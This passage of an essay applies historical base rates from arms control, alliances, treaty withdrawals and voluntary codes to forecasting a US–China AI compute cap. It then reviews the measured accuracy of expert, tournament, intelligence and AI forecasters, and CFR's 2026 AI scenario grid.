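Spies and satellites may be enough to detect cheating. If they aren't, the arming state has to allow inspections. The more the inspecting state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal is then possible only if some level of monitoring can expose cheating without endangering the inspected state.

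The theory explains why the great powers limited their largest warships between the world wars but never agreed on air or land forces. Those warships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them, and the limits restrained spending for over a decade. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so verification would have required inspectors. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out.

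During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, and the similar SALT I agreement succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count missile silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, so satellites alone were not enough to verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

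Coe and Vaynman's third case, Iraq, had no such solution. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and security offices, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and could have used what the inspectors saw. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the theory covers a large part of the history. Coe and Vaynman chose a few contrasting negotiations and did not count every attempt, so their theory doesn't provide a base rate, but it is useful for adjusting one. They expect limits to be harder to agree when the restricted capability resembles civilian technology, and give cyber weapons as an example. Limits on AI data centres look even harder to agree by this reasoning. Satellite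 images can show the building, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and an inspector who could tell the difference might also see valuable trade secrets.

### How often allies keep their promises

War shows fairly clearly whether states keep the promises they make in alliances. Researchers in the 1980s found that states had honoured only about a quarter of the alliances tested by war. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) examined the treaty texts and found that many alliances applied only to a named enemy or region, and some did not require anyone to fight. When it compared each state's conduct with what that state had promised, the rate rose to 74.5%.

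Their data stopped at the end of the Second World War. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the count to 2003, and the overall share of commitments honoured fell to 50%. Figures for defence pacts in Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) imply that allies honoured 36 of the 59 commitments tested before 1945 (61%) but only 6 of the 43 tested afterwards (14%). The most recent count, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, puts the rate at about two-thirds over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability since 1945, particularly among multilateral alliances, but attribute the multilateral figure to a few closely related cases.

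Storm argues that the low post-war numbers are misleading. War tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, against 53% in the earlier period. An alliance that deters attack never enters the sample, so the sample over-represents weak alliances that an enemy thought worth challenging. NATO is missing too. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the case is excluded because the attackers were not a state. The coding also requires an ally to join the war, so sending weapons does not count, even though many American treaties promise only to "act to meet the common danger".

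Forecasters will face the same problem with the planned US–China channel for AI incidents. A count of how often the two governments used it properly in a crisis would leave out any crisis that their regular contact had prevented.

### How often states leave

A government that no longer likes a treaty can also leave it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) distinguishes this from breaking the treaty. Most modern treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. Withdrawal is lawful and public, and it ends only future obligations, whereas breaches are often secret.

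Withdrawals are uncommon. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for the political science site Good Authority in 2026, count 387 withdrawals from 534 formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022. In a given year, a country had about a 2% chance of leaving at least one organisation. Most countries belong to many organisations, so the chance of leaving any particular one was much lower, and 2% is too high to use in the survival formula.

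Half of the states that withdrew later returned. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, about two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate changes. Helfer's examples include the United States, which left the UN's labour and cultural organisations in the 1970s and 1980s and rejoined after the organisations had changed. Forecasters who ask whether an arrangement will survive should therefore specify whether a temporary absence counts as an end.

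Counts of withdrawals depend heavily on what researchers include. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that the United States has left 18 formal organisations in its history. The *ExitUS Dataset*, which also covers agreements and other ways of withdrawing support, has more than 160 American cases since 1945. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a study of the UN's treaty archive, counts over 4,800 withdrawals worldwide between 1919 and 2019. It also finds that states leave economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security agreements. In Hoffman's results, trade treaties have the best record of achieving their aims, yet they belong to a group that states leave comparatively often, so durability and effectiveness evidently need separate forecasts.

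Exit rates also miss cases where a country stops participating in a treaty without withdrawing from it. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but did not withdraw, and the treaty remained formally in force until it expired in February 2026.

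### How well companies keep voluntary codes

The best-known evidence on industry codes comes from Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies adopted after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. In a 2000 paper, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members and found no sign that joining sped up environmental improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so companies with poor records could join to help their reputations and change little.

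AI developers appear to have done somewhat better. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Low scores on this commitment show a lack of evidence more than a broken promise, because a company with good security may prefer not to describe it.

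An audit that scores a company only against its current policy would also miss changes to that policy, such as Anthropic's removal in 2026 of its pledge to pause.

### Why high compliance may mean little

States mostly sign treaties they already intend to follow. Suppose that 60 of 100 states would limit some activity even without a treaty, and 40 would not. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second sign a treaty requiring that limit, 54 signatories comply and 4 don't, a compliance rate of 93%. Among the 42 states that don't sign, only 6, or 14%, behave as the treaty requires. The treaty looks very successful even though it hasn't changed any state's behaviour.

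In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued, against scholars who took high compliance as good news, that states comply with most treaties because most treaties ask for little beyond what the parties would have done anyway. Leeds makes the related point in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that leaders who form alliances probably mean to honour them, because forming one requires sacrifices. She looks for the causes of broken alliances in changes after signature and in states that lose little by breaking their word.

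Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful measured effects of any treaty in their review, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for violations. In that case, some of the measured harm may reflect which governments signed, although the reviewed studies try to correct for this.

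This matters little to a forecaster who only wants to know whether an arrangement will last, since a treaty that requires nothing difficult probably will. But the survival rate of undemanding treaties is misleading when applied to a demanding one, such as a limit that would make both countries give up AI systems they want to build.

### One question from three classes

Suppose the United States and China have brought into force a binding cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a single model. Will the cap last five years?

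Arms control has an encouraging record. Washington and Moscow brought six major agreements limiting nuclear weapons or missile defences into force: SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty, START I, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START. All six lasted at least five years, so Laplace's rule gives an 88% chance that a similar agreement would last that long once in force. Counting from signature adds two failures, SALT II and START II, which never entered into force, and lowers the estimate to 70%.

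All 16 free trade agreements that the United States has brought into force since 1985, counting NAFTA and its successor separately, lasted at least five years. But the closest precedent is the "Phase One" trade deal that the United States and China signed in January 2020, which failed. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought only 58% of the American exports it had promised to buy by the end of 2021. Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of success after a single failure, but an estimate based on one case is hardly evidence at all.

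For voluntary codes, the closest figure to a base rate is the 52% average in the audit by Wang and colleagues. If we crudely treat that as the chance that one party keeps its promise, and assume the two parties act independently, the chance that both keep their promises is about 27%.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits, from entry into force | 6 of 6 lasted five years | 88% |
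| The same, from signature | 6 of 8 | 70% |
| US free trade agreements | 16 of 16 | 94% |
| The 2020 US–China trade deal | 0 of 1 kept | 33% |
| Voluntary AI commitments | 52% for each of two parties | 27% |

These figures differ partly because most of the treaty figures measure survival, whereas the figure for codes measures compliance. If parties to a surviving treaty comply about as often as allies have honoured their alliances, roughly two-thirds of the time, the 88% for arms control becomes 58% and the 94% for trade becomes 63%. A forecaster who gives arms control 50% of the weight, codes 30% and trade 20% would then estimate 50%. One who thinks the cap would work like a voluntary code, and gives codes 70%, arms control 20% and trade 10%, would estimate 37%. The two still disagree because they classify the cap differently, and counting more past cases won't settle that.

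All of these figures assume that governments have already made a deal, and the arms-control record is much less encouraging about whether they will. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments mostly agreed to limits they could verify, which would help explain why the limits lasted. An unverifiable cap on AI training, signed by two governments after a frightening accident, would be unlike the agreements behind the 88% figure.

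### Whether AI belongs to any class

One can object that all three classes are the wrong comparison for AI. Warships and missile silos took years to build, so a numerical limit stayed meaningful for a long time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a cap on training compute could become useless even if everyone obeys it. Governments also owned the weapons they agreed to limit, but private companies build the leading AI models, so a state would have to control those companies to keep its word. Trade agreements do govern private firms, but a shipment is much easier to inspect than a training run.

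These are good reasons to distrust any of the percentages in the table, but weaker reasons to ignore past cases. A forecaster without past cases still needs a number, and usually bases it on the latest summit or a persuasive story. Early forecasters of nuclear proliferation had little history to consult, and many expected far more nuclear states than there are today.

Suppose the true chance that the cap lasts and the parties comply is 45%. Forecasting 58%, the adjusted arms-control figure, worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.02. A forecaster who is impressed by a warm summit and says 90% worsens it by about 0.20, while one who says 50% worsens it by only 0.0025. A forecast based on a poor reference class is better than one based on a vivid story, but it can still be worse than admitting ignorance. When the plausible classes disagree as widely as they do here, a forecaster should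 stay near the middle until there is a specific reason to move.

The text of an actual agreement could change how much weight the arms-control record deserves. A cap that relied on each government's word would resemble the failed interwar talks on air forces more than SALT I. The record would deserve more weight if engineers could build a device that reported how much computing a data centre had used for training and nothing else, since it would serve the same purpose as the factory sensor under the INF Treaty.

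## The measured record of experts and tournaments in world politics

Anyone can apply a base rate without knowing the details of a case, so expert judgement is worth having only if it is more accurate than such simple rules. Since the 1980s, psychologists have collected and scored enough forecasts about wars, leaders and borders to check whether it is. Most of these forecasts looked ahead less than a year, so they are better evidence of how well experts can predict the outcome of a summit next spring than of how well they can predict whether a treaty will survive until 2031.

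### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years on the first large test of expert forecasts and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the test covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects from economic growth to the risk of war between states. Most questions were about events one, three or five years ahead. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

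Tetlock compared the experts with educated people from other fields and with mechanical rules, such as always predicting no change or assigning every outcome its base rate.

These rules are hard to beat when change is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 policies change during a year. Predicting no change every time gives a Brier score of 0.10, and saying 10% every time gives 0.09. An expert gives 60% to 15 of the policies, of which 6 change, and 5% to the other 85, of which 4 change. The expert has spotted most of the changes in advance but scores 0.08, only 0.01 better than saying 10% every time. Much of what an expert knows about a stable field makes little difference to the average score.

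Tetlock's experts struggled to beat well-informed outsiders. They also struggled to beat the base-rate rule on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and they were overconfident. The people Tetlock called foxes, who were comfortable with ambiguity and drew on many ideas, did better than those he called hedgehogs, who wanted firm conclusions.

Journalists and politicians often summarise these results as experts doing no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They also deny that the 2005 study proved forecasting futile beyond three or five years, since it presented no data on longer periods. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes another objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought the chimp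 comparison unfair because Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers. A random guesser could therefore never choose something absurd, like growth of a million per cent. Collins replies that the simple rules are the proper standard anyway, and the experts did poorly by that standard.

The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get them to take part, and there was no prize. His results describe how well experts forecast when there is no public record of their accuracy, and most experts comment on AI governance under the same condition.

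### The US intelligence community's tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find out how accurate forecasts could get. IARPA set the questions, and five university-based teams each recruited forecasters and chose how to combine their answers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

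*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. The project recruited more than 2,000 people with at least a bachelor's degree to forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the top 2% (60 people) into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

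The table gives the average scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
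| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone scored hardly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% on a yes-or-no question. Teamwork helped throughout. Training helped less reliably, and trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week. Forecasts improved greatly over time. In the last week, the weakest group did about as well as the superforecasters had in the first, although the average question was open for only 102 days.

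Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of the project's advantage over rival teams to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. They report that training improved accuracy by about 10% compared with no training, and that teams or prediction markets improved it by about 10% compared with working alone. The largest gain, 35%, came from replacing a plain average of the forecasts with better statistical methods. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The project's best method beat the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

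The statistical method gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts. It then pushed the combined probability away from 50%, a step called extremizing. A common formula turns a forecast $f$ into

$$t=\frac{f^a}{f^a+(1-f)^a}$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. Suppose five people start at 50% on whether a summit will take place, and each then learns a different piece of good news that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all five pieces of news would multiply the odds together and reach about 99%. Extremizing with $a=2.2$ gives 87%, which recovers part of the difference. If all five had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse. Outsiders who forecast US–China talks on AI rely heavily on the same few official statements, so they may gain less from the method than IARPA's forecasters did.

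Superforecasters kept their advantage two years in a row, according to Mellers (2015) in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. Many psychologists had expected people chosen for one good year to fall back towards the average, as lucky winners do. Tetlock (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, also found that individual skill was consistent over time. Among the 743 participants, the more accurate ones tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds.

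But superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and they had excellent teammates. Nobody randomly assigned average forecasters to an elite team, so the tournament can't show how much of the advantage was talent.

According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the project's best method of combining forecasts beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information by about 30%. This account is more cautious than the popular claim that superforecasters themselves beat the analysts by that margin, and it is probably correct. An organisation that hires a few superforecasters and averages their answers shouldn't expect the same margin.

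The choice of questions also limits what the tournament can show. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and that IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. That range leaves out the very unlikely events that often matter most. Any forecasting method can also fail when something unexpected happens. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a lethal confrontation would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone because they had lowered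 their estimates further, which had been the right adjustment until that day.

### Intelligence analysts at work

Unlike tournament volunteers, who answer other people's questions in their spare time, government analysts choose what to predict, and ministers read their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports between March 2005 and December 2011. They could do this because the unit gave numerical probabilities for most of its forecasts. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

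The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's 2005 study. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they gave a 75% chance happened more than 75% of the time, and the underconfidence was worse on hard or important subjects. Mandel and Barnes found that extremizing the forecasts, again with $a=2.2$, cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

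These figures look far better than Tetlock's, but the two groups answered different questions. Analysts who choose their own subjects can avoid the ones they know least about. Mandel and Barnes also excluded about 20% of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous. Including them with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090, so the exclusions don't explain the result. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 3,622 forecasts, tested whether easy topics explained it. Skill was just as good among the reports' authoritative key judgements, which is some evidence that they didn't.

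It is unclear how many of the forecasts predicted no change. Another published example is a forecast that distrust is almost certain to prevent a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. A judge would mark that as an event that happened, although nothing changed. The share of forecasts that came true therefore doesn't show how well someone would have done by always predicting no change. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that analysts can judge how certain they should be, but weaker evidence that they can foresee change.

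The forecasts again looked ahead at most about a year. Those made six months to a year ahead were no worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't than those for the first six months, which is mildly encouraging for questions such as whether the US–China dialogue will meet again next summer.

### What words lose

The Canadian unit was unusual in using numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their written advice to President Kennedy said the plan had a "fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a test of the claim, often made in defence of such language, that world politics is too complex for precise probabilities to mean anything.

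If that were true, rounding people's forecasts would do no harm, and might even help by pulling overconfident people back from the extremes. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people from the IARPA tournament to match the ways officials usually express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we judge" imply only that something is more likely than not, so they divide the scale into two parts. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and the official US list of terms, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", divides it into seven.

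Rounding the forecasts consistently made them less accurate, even with seven categories. The result didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short horizons or the choice of scoring rule. A broad range of forecasters could make finer distinctions than the official terms allow.

Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities, and they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding each one to the midpoint of one of several equal categories of width $w$ adds $w^2/12$ to the expected Brier score. That is about 0.021 with two categories, 0.009 with three and 0.002 with seven. Real forecasters know less, so they have less precision to lose.

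Using only seven categories can lose a lot of precision in a forecast that covers several years. A minister could be told that collapse is "very unlikely" whether the yearly risk is 1% or 10%. The arrangement would have a 95% chance of lasting five years at the lower risk and a 59% chance at the higher one.

Vague wording also makes it difficult to tell who forecasts well. To test whether the US intelligence community's internal prediction market was more accurate than its written reports, researchers asked analysts to read the reports and estimate the probabilities the text implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that the analysts' estimates closely matched their own opinions. The comparison may therefore have measured the analysts' accuracy instead of the reports'. Many published predictions about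 AI governance would pose the same problem, because they use words such as "likely" and leave readers to supply the probability.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Only one of these studies provides direct evidence about long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and generalists to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last outcomes became known in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts.

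The 1988 group had 13 members, of whom 4 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. The 1997 group had 34 members, 11 of them proliferation experts. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a verifiable test explosion. Each group's list had 21 entries, mostly countries that had, or might plausibly start, a weapons programme. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, covering territorial disputes and secession, and 9 of its members counted as experts on those subjects.

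Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly. Nobody could name the US president 25 years ahead, but someone might well predict which countries were most likely to build nuclear weapons. Leaving out obvious cases such as Iceland kept the task from being too easy.

Three countries crossed the nuclear proliferation threshold. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Across both rounds of forecasts, 5 of the 42 proliferation questions and 9 of the 40 border questions resolved yes within 25 years.

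| Brier score | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

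Averaged over the three periods, proliferation experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both groups beat the base-rate rule on borders, even though the researchers had calculated the base rates from the outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

The proliferation experts' advantage came almost entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did go nuclear and 9% to the others, whereas non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Of the forecasts above 50%, 23% of the experts' were false alarms, compared with 45% of the non-experts', which is evidence against the suspicion that specialists exaggerate a danger their careers depend on.

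Most forecasters underestimated how risk accumulates over time. Under the survival formula, which assumes a constant yearly risk, a 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. People who gave a risk of 10% or more for the first five years mostly raised it too little for the longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula. Anyone who uses a panel's five-year forecasts of AI agreements can guard against this error by also asking for a yearly risk and checking whether the two are consistent.

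Averaging forecasts also helped, especially over 25 years, where a group's average was more accurate than most of its members. Over that period, a plain average did slightly better than a more sophisticated method that had done better over 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that little specialised knowledge remains useful after 25 years, so forecasters disagree mainly because of random error, which a plain average removes.

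All of this depends on very little evidence. The five yes answers on proliferation came from three countries, two of which tested weapons within weeks of each other. Each country was also counted at three overlapping time horizons, so the significance tests probably overstate the strength of the result. A few people who happened to worry about Pakistan and North Korea in 1997 would have earned nearly all the credit available in that round. Tetlock and colleagues found that the experts' advantage remained when they looked only at those three countries, so it didn't come merely from dismissing easy cases like Sweden, but the experts may still have been lucky about the three.

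The probability scale was also coarse. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% to zero, so those who saw a 4% risk gave the same answer as those who saw none. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. They might have done better under good conditions, so the study doesn't show the limit of what experts can do.

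So few events decide the scores that a different course of history could have changed them. Treating Iran as having built a bomb by 2022 slightly increases the proliferation experts' advantage. But these experts also gave lower chances of nuclear war than the others did, and if one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than non-experts on that question, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a starting point for better ones and admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. Whether the study bears on the sceptics' claim that long-range prediction is impossible is a separate argument.

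### From nuclear restraint to AI restraint

Of the subjects in these studies, nuclear proliferation is the closest to the survival of an AI agreement. Some countries could build a bomb but refrain, usually under a treaty, and forecasters estimate the chance that this restraint will end within a given number of years. Whether the United States and China will still be observing a limit on AI training in 2031 is the same kind of question. In both cases, the pressure to abandon restraint comes largely from rivals, and one state's decision can prompt another's, as India's nuclear tests prompted Pakistan's.

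The experts' reasoning may also apply to limits on AI. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to a few questions would reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could change its mind. Someone assessing a limit on AI could ask whether a party is already preparing to exceed it, how much that party thinks falling behind would hurt it, and what the other side could offer or threaten.

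The comparison fails in several ways, however. A nuclear test is visible around the world, while a breach of a limit on AI training could stay hidden for years. Tetlock's question avoided a similar problem by asking only about declared weapons. Israel, which most governments believe has a nuclear arsenal, did not count as a nuclear power because it had declared nothing.

Proliferation also depends on engineering that hardly changes. A state needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes years. The experts of 1988 had four decades of cases to learn from, while people forecasting AI agreements in 2026 have only a few years of cases, and the technology those agreements cover may be obsolete before the forecast resolves.

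The difference that worries me most is that proliferation questions concern one country's decision, while an AI agreement depends on at least two parties.

Border disputes also depend on bargaining, leaders and domestic politics, and expertise gave no advantage in forecasting them. Specialists in AI policy may therefore not outperform well-informed generalists at forecasting whether an agreement will last. It is safer to ask both groups and average their answers.

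### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now forecast too. Developers usually take a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude and add software that guides it through a long search for evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from mid-2026, describes one system that read 212 sources in five minutes and charged $8 for a forecast. Its author judged the best systems and the best people too close to rank overall, though the systems may be slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

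ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts by models and people on the same questions. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A linear extrapolation of the models' earlier scores had them matching superforecasters in about November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to the present one.

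The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and military strikes. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance of an AI winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of one winning before 2030. Luck can greatly affect the rankings in a contest of fifty questions, particularly with many entrants, so a single third-place finish is only modest evidence that AI systems are now among the best forecasters.

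How much further forecasts can improve is disputed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. They think good forecasters' Brier scores are already close to the best that skill can achieve. Their prediction will have failed if AI systems clearly beat trained people in forecasting contests over the next few years.

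None of these contests can yet show how well AI systems forecast the survival of an international agreement. A seasonal Cup's questions must resolve within months, and a set of fifty can include only a few on diplomacy, too few to score separately. Researchers can't easily avoid waiting for outcomes by testing a current model on past events, because it may have learned the results in training. Scoring a five-year forecast fairly means either waiting five years or using a model whose training data ended five years ago, which would be far weaker than today's models.

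The Astral Codex Ten post reports two AI systems' forecasts, 1% and 2.2%, of the chance that the United States and China would agree a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The post says the subject is probably outside what the systems are good at, but also admits that the writer's own movement was spending heavily to bring such a treaty about. The doubt is reasonable because the systems have no relevant track record, but it applies equally to forecasts the writer would have preferred. The agreement between the two systems adds little, since they may rely on similar models and the same published sources. The post also gives no deadline, so a judge could score the forecasts only if such a treaty appeared.

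## Scenarios and what they do to judgement

A forecasting tournament can miss an event that none of its question writers thought of. Scenarios can raise problems that a list of questions would leave out, but when the writers give no probabilities, readers tend to supply their own. Experiments since the 1980s have found that these estimates are often too high and can rise as the scenario gets more detailed.

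### Building four worlds from two axes

Many scenario sets are two-by-two grids. The writers choose a subject and a date, then list the forces that could shape the outcome. They pick two that matter a great deal and could plausibly go either way. Each becomes an axis between two extremes, and crossing the axes gives four worlds. The writers name each world, describe how it could come about, and ask how a given policy would fare in it.

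The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, built a set like this in 2026 to study how AI might change the international order by 2035. The two axes are the concentration of capability and the coherence of governance. The project's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines the ends of both. Capability is highly concentrated if two or three actors can build the most advanced AI systems, and widely distributed if dozens can. Governance is fully coherent if all major countries follow common rules with enforcement, and fully fragmented if each runs its own competing framework.

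| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated capability | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| Diffused capability | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

In Regulated Bipolarity, for instance, the United States and China might be the only countries with the most advanced AI systems and might enforce the same limits on them. In Fragmented Multipolarity, dozens of governments and companies could build such systems under conflicting rules.

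A two-axis grid covers every combination of its axes but leaves out everything else. CFR's grid, for example, leaves out whether people can control the most capable systems. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a workshop that the Canadian government co-hosted in March 2025, includes that variable alongside the speed of progress and the number of leading developers. Five speeds, two levels of control and three patterns of competition would give 30 combinations, but the workshop considered five scenarios, which the organisers chose because they illustrated neglected risks. ODNI's *Scenarios for 2040*, from the US intelligence community, similarly built five worlds from three uncertainties. Such selections leave out most combinations, so the probabilities of the published scenarios need not add up to 100%.

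### What CFR's respondents expected

CFR surveyed its own members and people at partner institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026, and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 237 people completed every section and 119 stopped after the first two. On a published scale where 100 means fully coherent governance, the mean answer was 32 and the median 29. Over 80% of answers were below the midpoint.

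Respondents were split on capability, with 46% leaning towards concentration, 54% towards diffusion, and only 10% choosing a position between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring much more data and computing power, which few can afford, or that they may have understood "diffusion" differently. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, their shorter summary, includes only the first explanation. The omission matters because, if respondents understood "diffusion" differently, the two camps might expect much the same world.

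The majority for diffusion also depends on the respondents' ages. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64. If people 65 or older had made up less than about 28% of the sample, the majority would have expected concentration.

Respondents' location is a bigger concern for the results on governance. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America and 3%, about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific. Respondents thought a US–China bilateral agreement was the most likely origin of any binding multilateral framework, so their forecast depends heavily on Beijing's choices, but hardly any of them worked near China. CFR does not claim that its sample is representative. As the long-range forecasts about borders showed, specialists can be no better than informed outsiders at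 predicting matters that depend on bargaining between states.

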